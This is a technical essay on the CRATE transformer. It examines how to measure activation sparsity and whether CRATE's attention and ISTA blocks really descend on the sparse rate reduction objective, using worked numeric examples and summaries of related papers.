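$$\min_{A \ge 0}\; \lambda\|A\|_1 + \tfrac12\|Z - DA\|_F^2 .$$

Here $Z$ contains the tokens that enter the block, $A$ is the sparse code to be found, $\|A\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the last term is the squared error when the dictionary $D$ rebuilds the tokens from the code. The block starts from $A = Z$ and makes one update:

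1. It takes a gradient step on the reconstruction error, which adds $\eta D^{\top}(Z - DZ)$ to the guess. If $D$ is exactly orthogonal, the result is $(1-\eta)Z + \eta D^{\top}Z$. With the default $\eta = 0.1$, that is nine tenths of the old coordinates plus one tenth of the token's coordinates in the dictionary.
2. It subtracts the threshold $\eta\lambda$ from every entry. This step comes from the penalty on $\|A\|_1$. The default $\lambda$ is also 0.1, so the threshold is 0.01.
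3. It applies the ReLU, which comes from the constraint that the code has no negative entries.

An entry of the output is zero whenever its value after the gradient step is 0.01 or less. The published pseudocode applies LayerNorm just before the block, so at the start of training each token's entries have mean 0 and variance 1. If they are also roughly normally distributed, and the gradient step changes their distribution little, the ReLU alone sets 50% of them to zero. The 0.01 threshold raises this to 50.4%.

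Nearly all the zeros thus come from the nonnegativity constraint rather than the sparsity penalty. Without the constraint, the same algorithm would zero only the entries between −0.01 and 0.01, less than 1% of the total. Sparse rate reduction does not include this constraint. Yu and colleagues add it because a nonnegative entry can represent how strongly a token uses a column of the dictionary, and because earlier work found that it helps classification. Both reasons are sensible, but they have little to do with the term $\lambda\|Z\|_0$.

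Training can change the share of zeros through $D$ and LayerNorm's learned offsets. For example, an offset of −1 on one coordinate cuts the share of tokens where that coordinate is active from about 50% to about 16%, if the gradient step changes little. The offsets are not part of the objective, so it's worth checking how much of any gain in sparsity comes from them.

The ablations in the 2023 paper also suggest that the threshold $\eta\lambda$ has little effect on accuracy. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.5 lowered CRATE-Base's ImageNet accuracy only from 70.8% to 70.5%. Raising $\eta$ to 0.5 with $\lambda$ at 0.1 lowered it to 66.7%. The threshold is 0.05 in both that run and the $\lambda = 0.5$ run, so the larger gradient step must have caused the extra drop in accuracy. Yu and colleagues report only accuracies for these runs, so the effect of $\lambda$ on the trained network's zeros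 remains unknown.

A sparse code also has to reproduce the tokens. Setting every entry to zero makes the nonzero share 0 but discards all information about them. Reports of the nonzero share should therefore include the relative reconstruction error $\|Z - DA\|_F/\|Z\|_F$, where $Z$ is the tokens after the LayerNorm that precedes the block and $A$ is the block's output. This error may well be large after one small step, in which case the output is closer to a clipped copy of the tokens than to a code for them.

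### Zeros that need no learning

The first baseline for CRATE is a nonzero share of 50%, because a ReLU zeroes half of any set of values symmetric about zero. A layer with a share of 48% is only slightly sparser than one with random weights.

The share of nonzero entries can also fall with depth without any learning. Suppose a token's entries start out normally distributed, and each layer only subtracts the token's mean and applies a ReLU. The first ReLU leaves 50% of the entries nonzero. The token's mean is then positive, so subtracting it makes the zeros and the smallest positive entries negative, and the next ReLU sets them all to zero. Over the first four layers, the nonzero share is about 50%, 35%, 26% and 21%. These numbers are not a prediction for an untrained CRATE, because its attention block and dictionary add new values of both signs, which works against this effect. But they show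 that the right baseline may differ from layer to layer. An untrained copy of the network, measured at the same layers, provides that baseline.

Training can also produce far more than half zeros even when sparsity is not a goal. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that the share of exact zeros in the MLP layers of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was 94.8% with a ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. A model trained with SiLU, then fine-tuned and run with a ReLU, had 79.9%. The measured sparsity therefore depended almost entirely on the choice of activation function.

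### Choosing a cut-off

Many transformers use GELU, which multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls the effect of such functions "graded sparsity", because they shrink small inputs instead of removing them. For example, GELU turns −3 into −0.004, which is nearly zero but counts as nonzero. Comparing a GELU network with CRATE by counting exact zeros would therefore only show which network uses ReLU.

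The usual remedy is to treat entries below some cut-off as zero. The table gives the share of entries whose absolute value exceeds the cut-off when the inputs are standard normal:

| Cut-off | After ReLU | After GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 37% |

The cut-off barely affects the ReLU column but largely determines the GELU column. At a cut-off of 0.2, the order reverses and GELU looks sparser, because its negative outputs never go below −0.17 and so all count as zero. Since the choice of cut-off can change which activation looks sparser, a comparison like this needs the whole curve of sparsity against cut-off.

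Sparsity measured with an absolute cut-off also depends on the length of the token vectors. If a layer halves every token vector, more entries fall below 0.1 and the layer looks sparser, just as it looks more compressed when measured by the coding rate. Setting the cut-off as a fraction of the token's root-mean-square entry removes this dependence.

Methods that speed up language models by skipping small activations choose their cut-offs in different ways, not all of them suitable for measuring sparsity. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that CATS takes a target sparsity, such as 50%, and sets the cut-off at that percentile of the activations on sample data. This works well for saving computation, but it fixes the sparsity in advance, so every network would score 50%.

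*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) measures how many activation entries can be set to zero with little loss of performance. For each activation vector, the method keeps the largest entries until their absolute values add up to a fraction $p$ of the vector's total, and sets the rest to zero. It then lowers $p$ to find the "critical sparsity", the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance. This shows how many entries the network needs, which is arguably closer to what people mean by a sparse representation, but the result depends on the task and requires running the model many times.

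Even the count of exact zeros can depend on numerical precision. *BitSparse* (2026) counts zeros after a squared ReLU and notes that squaring can make very small numbers underflow to zero, so counting in 32-bit arithmetic is safest. For each layer, *BitSparse* also reports the lowest sparsity over 256 evaluation batches alongside the mean, which is an easy way to show how much sparsity varies.

### Measures that take size into account

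The nonzero share treats an entry of 0.0001 the same as an entry of 10. Other measures give large entries more weight.

The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of absolute values. The Hoyer index compares it with the ordinary length of the vector. For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries,

$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(x) = \frac{\sqrt n - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

It is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, sorts the absolute values from smallest to largest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, and computes

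$$\mathrm{Gini}(x) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{x_{(k)}}{\|x\|_1}\cdot\frac{n-k+\tfrac12}{n}.$$

It is also 0 when all entries are equal, but its maximum is $1 - 1/n$, as *Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning* (2023) notes. The maximum is 0.75 for four entries and almost 1 for 384.

These measures can disagree even on very short vectors:

| Token | Nonzero share | $\ell_1$ norm | Hoyer | Gini |
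|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 50% | 2 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 50% | 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 100% | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 100% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

By the share of nonzero entries, (1, 1, 0, 0) is sparser than (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). By the Hoyer and Gini indices, it is much less sparse, because its two nonzero entries are equal, while the other token has one entry far larger than the rest. The $\ell_1$ norm halves from the first row to the second, although only the scale changes.

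Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six properties that they thought any such measure should have. The results for four of them were:

| Change to the vector | Sparsity should | Count of zeros | $\ell_1$ (negated) | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move some size from a larger entry to a smaller one | fall | no | no | yes | yes |
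| Multiply all entries by one number | stay the same | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Add one amount to all entries | fall | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Append a copy of the vector | stay the same | no | no | no | yes |
| Let one entry grow very large | rise | no | no | yes | yes |
| Append a zero | rise | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only the Gini index has all six properties. The Hoyer index changes when a vector is joined to a copy of itself, but this matters little for long vectors and not at all when every vector has the same length, as in a comparison of layers within one CRATE model. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) prefers the Hoyer index for this reason and because the Gini index is slow to compute on high-dimensional data. The paper's formula for the Hoyer index takes the absolute value of the sum instead of the sum of the absolute values. That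 works after a ReLU, but when a token has mixed signs, its entries largely cancel in the sum, so even a dense token can score close to 1.

A test of CRATE's objective has to include the share of nonzero entries, because the objective contains their count. Hurley and Rickard call this count "completely inappropriate" when there is noise, but that is too harsh for CRATE, whose ReLU produces exact zeros. The $\ell_1$ norm is closest to what the ISTA block was designed to reduce, but it falls whenever tokens shrink, so it should be compared only between tokens of equal length. The Hoyer or Gini index is better for comparing CRATE with a network that has no exact zeros.

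These indices, which range from 0 to 1, need baselines too. For 384 normally distributed entries, the Hoyer index is about 0.21 and the Gini index about 0.41. Applying a ReLU to those entries raises the indices to about 0.46 and 0.71 without any learning, so a Gini index of 0.7 after a ReLU is no better than chance.

### Sparse tokens, selective units and dead units

A token is sparse if few of its coordinates are nonzero. A unit (one row of $Z$) is selective if it is nonzero for few tokens. The share of nonzero entries averages over rows and columns at once, so it can be the same for matrices whose nonzero entries are distributed differently.

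Two layers can have the same share of nonzero entries but very different representations. For example, suppose each layer represents four tokens with four coordinates each, and every token has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1. In the first layer, that entry is in a different row for each token. In the second, it is always in the first row, so all four tokens are identical. The nonzero share is 25% for every token in both layers, but each unit in the first layer is active for one token in four, while the second layer has one unit that is always active and three that never are. The coding rate does distinguish the layers. With $\alpha = 1$, $R$ is 1.39 nats in the first and 0.80 in the second.

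A unit that is zero for every input is called dead. Dead units make every token look sparser without making the remaining units any more selective. Suppose 192 of 384 units are dead and the others are each active for half of all tokens. The nonzero share is 25%, half the ReLU baseline, yet the live units are exactly at the baseline. In general,

$$\text{nonzero share} = \text{share of live units} \times \text{nonzero share among live units},$$

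and it is best to report both factors. The Hoyer and Gini indices have the same weakness, because a dead unit appends a zero to every token. Hurley and Rickard count the resulting rise in sparsity as a desirable property, which it is for a signal, but in a network it rewards wasted capacity. Removing dead units before computing any of these indices solves the problem.

Finding dead units requires pooling many inputs. A unit that is silent for one photograph may respond to another, so a per-image count will find too many. The 1,000 images that Yu and colleagues used would provide about 196,000 tokens, at 196 per image. If the tokens were independent, a unit active for one token in 100,000 would still have a 14% chance of being silent on all of them. Tokens from the same image are not independent, so the real chance is higher. It is therefore more accurate to call such units "silent on this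 sample" and report the sample size.

A histogram of how often each unit is active shows most of this information. A peak at zero indicates dead units, and a peak near 100% indicates units that are always on. The histogram doesn't show whether a selective unit also has a clear meaning.

### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Rotating the tokens and subspaces together does not change the coding rates, because the rates depend only on dot products, which any orthogonal matrix $Q$ preserves: $(QZ)^{\top}(QZ) = Z^{\top}Z$. Yu and colleagues call such properties intrinsic, and call sparsity extrinsic because it depends on the axes.

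Suppose each token has 384 coordinates and only one of them is nonzero. The nonzero share is 0.26% and the Hoyer index is 1. Applying one random rotation to all the tokens raises the share to 100% and lowers the Hoyer index to about 0.21, the value for random noise, but leaves $R$ unchanged. The paper *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations* proves that the standard axes are the sparsest basis for random vectors with a single spike.

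A rotation $Q$ doesn't destroy information, since multiplying by $Q^{\top}$ undoes it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes this point about autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. After the compressed code is rotated, a linear predictor that uses all of the code's coordinates works as well as before, but one that uses only a few may not. Sparsity therefore concerns how easily the information can be read from single coordinates, and a network can compress well without it.

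Randomly rotating the activations is a useful control. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this to language models and checked how well single units still matched single units in another model. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell in all twelve pairs of models. So the axes are not entirely arbitrary, even in networks that weren't designed for sparsity.

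For CRATE, the same random-rotation control can show whether training has aligned the tokens with the axes. It has to use the values just before the ISTA block's ReLU, because the ReLU sets coordinates to zero along the original axes and so always makes them look sparser than rotated ones. A Hoyer index for these values clearly above the average for random rotations would be evidence of learned alignment. Subtracting the mean token first is best, since a few large coordinates shared by all tokens would also raise the index.

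Compression and sparsity also need separate figures because the count can easily outweigh the coding rates in the objective's total. With $N = 196$ and $d = 384$, $Z$ has 75,264 entries. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the count enters the objective undivided, a fall of one percentage point in the nonzero share improves the total by 75 nats. All of $R^c$ was about 79 nats in the earlier example with tokens of length 1. A change in sparsity too small to see on a plot could then offset the loss of nearly all of a layer's compression.

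## Testing whether one attention step compresses

The harder half of the block claim is that the MSSA block lowers $R^c$ on fixed bases. Yu and colleagues derived the block from a gradient descent step on $R^c$, and an exact step of moderate size would lower $R^c$. The network's block only approximates that step, and Hu and colleagues argue that the approximations reverse the step's effect.

### From the gradient to the attention block

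Let $M_k = (U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)$ be the table of dot products between the tokens after projection onto subspace $k$. The gradient of the compression term is

$$\nabla R^c(Z;U) = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_kU_k^{\top}Z\,(I+\beta M_k)^{-1},$$

and a descent step with step size $\kappa$ replaces $Z$ with $Z - \kappa\nabla R^c$. Within each subspace, the gradient is the part of each projected token that a regression on the projected tokens fails to predict. Subtracting some of it makes the tokens more predictable from one another.

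The step is easiest to follow one direction at a time. Suppose the bases are orthonormal and the subspaces are perpendicular and fill the whole space. If the tokens have energy $s$ along one principal direction of a subspace, the exact step multiplies their components in that direction by

$$1-\frac{\kappa\beta}{1+\beta s}.$$

The exact step shrinks the tokens along every direction, and by a larger proportion along weak directions than strong ones. It therefore makes the tokens shorter and concentrates their energy in fewer directions.

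Five changes turn this step into the block that CRATE uses:

1. **The inverse becomes a short series.** Inverting a matrix for every subspace is slow, so Yu and colleagues replace $(I+\beta M_k)^{-1}$ with $I-\beta M_k$, the first two terms of an infinite series.
2. **Dot products become softmax weights.** They replace $M_k$ with $\mathrm{softmax}(M_k)$, because tokens from different subspaces should not help to predict one another. The softmax gives most weight to similar tokens and serves as a rough indicator of which tokens belong together.
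3. **The projections add up to the original token.** They replace $\sum_k U_kU_k^{\top}Z$ with $Z$. This is exact if the subspaces are perpendicular and fill the space.
4. **The shrinking factor disappears.** The first three changes give $(1-\kappa\beta)Z+\kappa\beta\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$, where $\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)=\beta\sum_k U_kU_k^{\top}Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(M_k)$. The implemented layer is $Z+\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$, without the factor $1-\kappa\beta$ on $Z$.
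5. **The output bases become free.** CRATE replaces $\beta[U_1,\dots,U_K]$ with the separate learned matrix $W$.

Yu and colleagues describe their approximations as perhaps the simplest possible choices and do not claim that the resulting design is optimal. They do not bound the combined error for this block, so the derivation does not show whether the block still lowers $R^c$.

The first change is safe only when the tokens are short relative to $\epsilon$. The series converges when the scaled energy $\beta s$ is below 1 in every direction, and two terms are a rough approximation even there:

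| Scaled energy $\beta s$ | Exact factor $1/(1+\beta s)$ | Two terms, $1-\beta s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −1 |

Above 1, the shortened series has the wrong sign. A step meant to shorten the tokens in that direction then lengthens them.

Whether the energies stay below 1 depends on normalisation. With 196 random tokens in 384 dimensions, six perpendicular subspaces and $\beta=1$, the scaled energies average 0.51 and range from about 0.1 to 1.3 if the tokens have length 1, as in the derivation. The series is then valid in most directions. If each entry instead has variance 1, as after an ordinary LayerNorm at initialisation, the energies average 196 and even the smallest are around 36, so the series is not valid in any direction.

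The softmax limits how much one step can lengthen a token. Its weights sum to one, so each head returns an average of projected tokens, which cannot be longer than the longest of them. With $\beta=1$, the block can therefore add at most about one typical token length per layer, whereas without the softmax a direction with $\beta s=196$ would grow almost 200-fold in one full step.

Anyone testing a network can still compute the exact step as a control. An algebraic identity moves the inverse to the other side of the projected tokens, where the matrix is only 64 by 64:

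$$U_k^{\top}Z(I+\beta M_k)^{-1}=(I+\beta U_k^{\top}ZZ^{\top}U_k)^{-1}U_k^{\top}Z.$$

Solving six such systems per layer is too slow for training at scale but easy for a test on a thousand images.

### A single token

The approximations differ even for one token with one coordinate. Let $z=1$, $\beta=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$, with a single subspace that contains the token. A softmax over one token always equals 1.

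| Step | New $z$ | $R^c$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.347 |
| Exact gradient | 0.75 | 0.223 |
| Series cut to two terms | 1 | 0.347 |
| Shrinking factor dropped as well | 1.5 | 0.589 |

The exact gradient is $1/(1+1)=0.5$, so the step subtracts 0.25. The two-term series gives a gradient of $1-1=0$, so the step leaves the token unchanged. The last row keeps the whole token and adds half of it, which raises $R^c$ by 70%.

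The example tests attention only partly, because a lone token has no neighbours to move towards and the block can change only its length. But it shows that cutting the series and dropping the shrinking factor have separate harmful effects. Cutting the series removes the descent in $R^c$, and dropping the factor turns a step that does nothing into one that raises $R^c$.

The one-token case is also relevant to a second justification for the block, which is that it denoises tokens. Yu and colleagues consider a token drawn from a mixture of subspaces with noise added, and derive the best estimate of the clean token. The estimate projects the noisy token onto each subspace and adds the projections, giving longer projections more weight. They note that MSSA matches this denoiser for one token at suitable settings, except for "one minor difference", which is that MSSA weights the heads equally.

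That difference matters a lot when the subspaces together span the whole space. Suppose the two subspaces are the coordinate axes, the token is $(2,1)$ and the noise variance is 0.5. The denoiser gives the first axis a weight of 0.95 and returns about $(1.91, 0.05)$, which is close to that axis. MSSA adds both projections in full and returns $(2,1)$, so it can denoise the token only by using other tokens.

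### The argument that attention decompresses

Hu and colleagues locate the problem in the Taylor expansion of the logarithm. Write $\lambda=1+\beta s$ for each eigenvalue inside the determinant, so that $R^c$ is the sum of $\tfrac12\log\lambda$ over all directions. To second order,

$$\tfrac12\log\lambda\;\ge\;\tfrac12(\lambda-1)-\tfrac14(\lambda-1)^2 .$$

The first term on the right comes from the tokens' total energy. Descending on it shrinks every token by the same proportion, which gives the shrinking factor in the derivation. The second term becomes attention. It has a minus sign, so descending on it increases $\lambda$. The implemented layer keeps attention but drops the shrinking factor, so it takes a descent step on only $-\tfrac14(\lambda-1)^2$. Hu and colleagues conclude that each update "secretly maximizes" $R^c$.

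Restoring the first term would not fully solve the problem, because the expansion is a lower bound on $\tfrac12\log\lambda$, and reducing a lower bound does not necessarily reduce the function. The bound is a parabola that peaks at $\lambda=2$, where the scaled energy is 1. Past the peak, the bound falls as $\lambda$ rises, so minimizing it from there increases the energy without limit and raises the true $R^c$.

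To check the argument numerically, Hu and colleagues stacked 12 untrained attention updates with no ISTA blocks. The tokens started as Gaussian noise of the size already described ($N=196$, $d=384$, $K=6$, with $\beta=1$), the bases were orthonormal, and the step size $\kappa$ was 1. At every layer, the update increased $R^c$, measured on that layer's own bases.

In an appendix, they ran other update rules in the same setting. The exact gradient lowered $R^c$ across the layers, which confirms that the approximations are responsible rather than the idea of descending on $R^c$. The full second-order expansion, which keeps the shrinking term, raised $R^c$, as did the second-order term alone, with or without the softmax.

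They also tried the first-order term alone. At these settings, with perpendicular subspaces that fill the space, that rule subtracts every token from itself, so every token becomes zero. $R^c$ is then also zero, the best possible score, even though the representation contains no information.

The experiment refutes the claim that $Z+\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$ is always a descent step on $R^c$ as defined. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, where the tokens are not noise, LayerNorm controls their length and $W$ replaces the output bases. In the full, untrained networks that Hu and colleagues measured, the SRR measure still falls over the first nine layers.

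### How much of the rise is only length

Since longer tokens have a higher $R^c$ in any arrangement, part of this rise may be only length. Simple algebra isolates the effect of the dropped shrinking factor. For any positive $t$,

$$Z+t\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)=(1+t)\left[\frac{1}{1+t}Z+\frac{t}{1+t}\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the derived update, including the shrinking factor, with $\kappa\beta=t/(1+t)$. The implemented layer has $t=1$, so its output is twice that of the derived update with $\kappa\beta=0.5$. Dropping the shrinking factor therefore has the same effect as changing the step size and then lengthening every token vector.

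The LayerNorm before the ISTA block removes any such common factor. Dropping the factor therefore has little effect on the next block's input, although it raises $R^c$ on the raw tokens. The two approximations inside MSSA, the short series and the softmax, still need testing.

The same algebra changes the interpretation of the attention-only experiment. Hu and colleagues describe the input as Gaussian but don't state its variance, which largely determines what the attention block does. If each entry has variance 1, a projected token's dot product with itself is about 64, while its dot products with other tokens are scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 8. The softmax then puts almost all the weight on the token itself. Each head returns its input nearly unchanged, so $\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)\approx Z$ and the layer roughly doubles every token.

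Doubling the length of every token vector adds about $\log 2=0.69$ nats to $R^c$ in each of 384 directions, or 266 nats per layer. Rescaling the output to its old total energy would remove this increase. The exact gradient step would lower $R^c$ at the first layer by only about 3 nats out of roughly 980.

If the tokens have length 1 instead, all the dot products are small, so the softmax weights are nearly equal and each token receives roughly the average of all tokens. $R^c$ rises by about 1 nat out of 76 at the first layer, and rescaling cancels this increase too.

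These are calculations for two possible inputs, not results from the experiment. With tokens of length 1, the full second-order expansion would lower $R^c$ at the first layer, since most scaled energies are below 1. Hu and colleagues report an increase in their appendix, which suggests that their tokens were longer. In that case, the rise in their main experiment could come almost entirely from doubling.

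### The same step with the energy held fixed

A small example shows what remains of the step's effect once changes in length are removed. Suppose the tokens have energies 3 and 1 in two directions, with $\beta=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$. We leave out the softmax so that we can follow each direction separately. For the last column, we rescale the tokens after the step to restore their total energy to 4.

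| Step | Energies after | $R^c$ | $R^c$ at the old total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Exact gradient | (2.30, 0.56) | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Series cut, shrinking factor kept | (12, 1) | 1.63 | 0.91 |
| Shrinking factor dropped as well | (18.75, 2.25) | 2.08 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues are right about the raw tokens, on which the implemented form doubles $R^c$. But at fixed energy it lowers $R^c$ from 1.04 to 0.94, so a defender of CRATE could be right that the step compresses under that condition.

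Without the softmax, the step always lowers $R^c$ at fixed energy, not just for these numbers, unless all the directions start out equally strong. It multiplies components in each direction by $1+\kappa\beta^2s$, which is larger for stronger directions, so the strongest directions end up with a larger share of the energy. Because the logarithm is concave, $R^c$ is lower when a fixed total energy is shared less equally. The exact step also favours strong directions, by shrinking them less, so to this limited extent the approximation preserves the effect of the gradient.

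The softmax spoils the guarantee. Take two tokens in a two-dimensional subspace, again with energies 3 and 1, and apply the real update, $Z+0.5\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$:

- If the tokens are perpendicular, at $(1.73, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, $R^c$ goes from 1.040 to 1.537. At the old total energy it is 1.022, so the step compresses slightly.
- If the tokens are at $(1.22, 0.71)$ and $(-1.22, 0.71)$, $R^c$ goes from 1.040 to 1.585. At the old total energy it is 1.046, so the step decompresses slightly.

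Both pairs have the same $R^c$ before the step. In the second pair, the tokens share their vertical component and differ in the horizontal one. Averaging preserves the shared component and partly cancels the other, so the vertical component grows faster. The vertical component is the weaker one here, so strengthening it spreads the energy more evenly.

With the softmax, the outcome therefore depends on whether the tokens' shared components are already strong. They may well be strong in a photograph, since neighbouring patches often look alike, but this has to be measured.

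A step can also lower $R^c$ at fixed energy without improving the objective. Suppose the two directions in the table are separate one-dimensional subspaces, so the scale factor for $R$ is 2. At fixed energy, the step without softmax makes the tokens more compact, lowering $R^c$ from 1.04 to 0.94. But the tokens also lose some of the spread that the objective rewards, so $R$ falls from 1.52 to 1.36 and the difference $R-R^c$ falls from 0.48 to 0.42.

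The illustration above uses invented tokens. For a real network, a tester can rescale $Z^{\ell+1/2}$ to the total energy of $Z^{\ell}$, repeat the fixed-basis comparison across the attention block, and then do the same for an exact gradient step from the same $Z^{\ell}$.

If the rescaled $R^c$ falls, the block rearranges the tokens in the intended direction even though it lengthens them. If it rises, the objection by Hu and colleagues still holds after the correction for length. The size of any fall should be judged against the exact step, since a fall of 1 nat means little if the exact step achieves 30.

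Any update $\Delta Z$ can also be split into a multiple of $Z$, which only changes length, and a remainder $V$, which only rearranges the tokens. The inner product of each part with $\nabla R^c$ gives its first-order effect on $R^c$. In the last row of the table, the change in length contributes $+1.56$ and the rearrangement $-0.19$. A plot of raw $R^c$ shows only the sum of these effects, so the increase from length hides the decrease from rearrangement. The split is reliable only for small updates, so for a full layer the rescaled comparison deserves more weight.

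### Changing the sign or the output matrix

Hu and colleagues built variants of CRATE that differ only in how the attention output returns to the tokens, which makes them useful for testing what the derivation contributes.

| Variant | Attention update | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C ("conceptual") | Add the head outputs, mapped back through $U$ | Follows the derived formula |
| CRATE-N ("negative") | Subtract them instead | Meant to lower $R^c$ |
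| CRATE-T ("transpose") | Add them, mapped back through $U^{\top}$ | Avoids the extra parameters of $W$ |
| CRATE | Add them, mapped back through a free matrix $W$ | The published network |

CRATE-N reverses the sign to undo the decompression. Hu and colleagues describe it as closer to the objective, which is plausible for small steps on raw tokens. With energies $(3,1)$, a step of 0.1 and no softmax, subtracting lowers $R^c$ from 1.04 to 0.75.

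But CRATE-N does not restore the gradient, because subtracting attention shrinks strong directions most, whereas the exact step shrinks weak directions most. In the example just given, $R^c$ at fixed energy rises to 1.08 because the two energies have become more equal. In the attention-only setting with entries of variance 1, $\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)\approx Z$, so a full CRATE-N step would nearly cancel the tokens, which would look like excellent compression when measured by raw $R^c$.

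Subtracting MSSA is supposed to compress the tokens in CRATE-N, but CRATE's designers use the same reversed sign for the opposite purpose. They built an autoencoder, which encodes an input and then rebuilds it, with a decoder meant to undo the encoder's compression. Each decoder layer multiplies the tokens by a learned matrix and then subtracts MSSA, which the designers describe as approximate ascent on $R^c$.

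The two descriptions conflict only if they refer to the same measurement. Subtracting attention tends to lower $R^c$ on raw tokens because it shortens the token vectors, but at fixed energy and without the softmax, a small subtraction raises $R^c$. Anyone who calls either network "faithful to the objective" should say which comparison they mean.

CRATE-T is harder to connect to $R^c$. It replaces CRATE-C's output matrix $[U_1,\dots,U_K]$ with its transpose, which has the right shape because the matrix is square when $d=Kp$. CRATE-C returns each head's output to the subspace it came from, but CRATE-T generally sends it elsewhere, so the argument about the sign of the second-order term no longer applies. Hu and colleagues chose the transpose because it gave better accuracy than the identity matrix or a fixed random matrix.

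The published CRATE has a free 384-by-384 matrix $W$ in each of its 12 layers at this size, and these matrices account for 1.77 million of the model's 5.71 million parameters. The free $W$ also weakens the sign objection as a claim about trained networks, because training could make $W$ resemble $-U$, which would turn CRATE into CRATE-N, or could give each head its own sign.

The learned weights show how close a network has come to either case. Let $W_k$ be the $p$ columns of $W$ that multiply the output of head $k$. The cosine between $W_k$ and $U_k$, both flattened into vectors, is 1 if the head follows the derived formula up to scale and −1 if it reverses the sign. For two unrelated random matrices of this size, the cosine would typically be within 0.01 of zero. If it were also near zero for a trained head, neither the derivation nor the sign objection would describe that head, and only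 the measurement of $R^c$ before and after the block would be informative.

### What the denoising theorem covers

CRATE's designers proved a theorem about the exact gradient, which is the best theoretical support for the block. They assume that every token lies in one of the $K$ subspaces, apart from a very small amount of Gaussian noise. They also assume that tokens fall into the subspaces independently and with equal probability, and that the numbers of tokens, dimensions and subspaces have proportions like those in practical transformers. Under these conditions, the negative gradient of $R^c$ at each token points towards the token's nearest subspace, so descending on $R^c$ is a form of denoising.

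In the setting of the theorem, lowering $R^c$ moves tokens to the right place, even though $R^c$ never assigns a token to a subspace.

Hu and colleagues object to the steps between the exact gradient and the attention block. This result does not answer them, because the exact gradient also lowered $R^c$ in their own control. The theorem's low-noise condition does not guard against the error in the series, because the scaled energies measure the tokens' main signal as well as their noise. Tokens can lie almost exactly in their subspaces and still have scaled energies far above 1.

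The implemented block also differs from a denoiser. A token may have a large component in its own subspace and a little noise in another. Denoising would move the token to its nearest subspace by subtracting the noise. The implemented layer instead keeps the whole token, including the noise, and adds averages of other tokens' projections. If those averages reinforce the main component, the noise becomes smaller relative to the signal, and a later LayerNorm then reduces the noise in absolute terms. Otherwise, nothing in the layer is designed to remove it.

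So the theorem makes relative compression plausible for tokens that already fit the subspace model. We would still need to test whether a trained network's tokens fit that model when the bases are learned from a classification loss. A direct test would compare the attention block's update for each token with the direction to the token's nearest subspace, and check whether the share of energy in the best subspace rises from the block's input to its output.

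### Training layers to descend

Another response is to make descent a condition of training instead of relying on the derivation, as Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) do in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*. They state that trained unrolled transformers, including CRATE, do not improve steadily from layer to layer, and they give two reasons. First, training does not guarantee that the learned weights meet the conditions under which each layer would lower its objective. Second, training creates a two-level problem, in which the weights minimise one function while the layers are supposed to minimise another, and the architecture was not designed for this.

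Their remedy is a constraint on every layer:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X,\Phi_{\ell}(X))\big]\le(1-\alpha_{\ell})\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(X,\Phi_{\ell-1}(X))\big],$$

where $\Phi_{\ell}(X)$ is the output of layer $\ell$, $f$ is the training loss and $\alpha_{\ell}$ is the required fractional improvement. With $\alpha_{\ell}=0.1$, for example, each layer has to cut the average loss by at least 10%. Training assigns each constraint a penalty weight, raises the weight while the layer violates the constraint, and lets it fall once the layer complies. The network's own weights are updated in alternation with these penalties.

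A 24-layer text classifier based on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, shows the effect. With ordinary training, its loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at the nineteenth, but the loss fell much more smoothly when the constraints were added. The constrained model also lost less accuracy when the researchers added noise to its input embeddings.

However, this is descent on the classification loss, not on $R^c$, so a network could satisfy every constraint while its tokens spread out within their subspaces. The guarantee is also about averages over inputs. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues show that each constraint holds approximately with probability $1-\delta$, and take the probability that all $L$ hold to be $(1-\delta)^L$, which is only 29% for $\delta=0.05$ and 24 layers. Their convergence theorem therefore concerns the best layer reached so far as the number of layers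 grows, and does not guarantee that every layer improves on the last.

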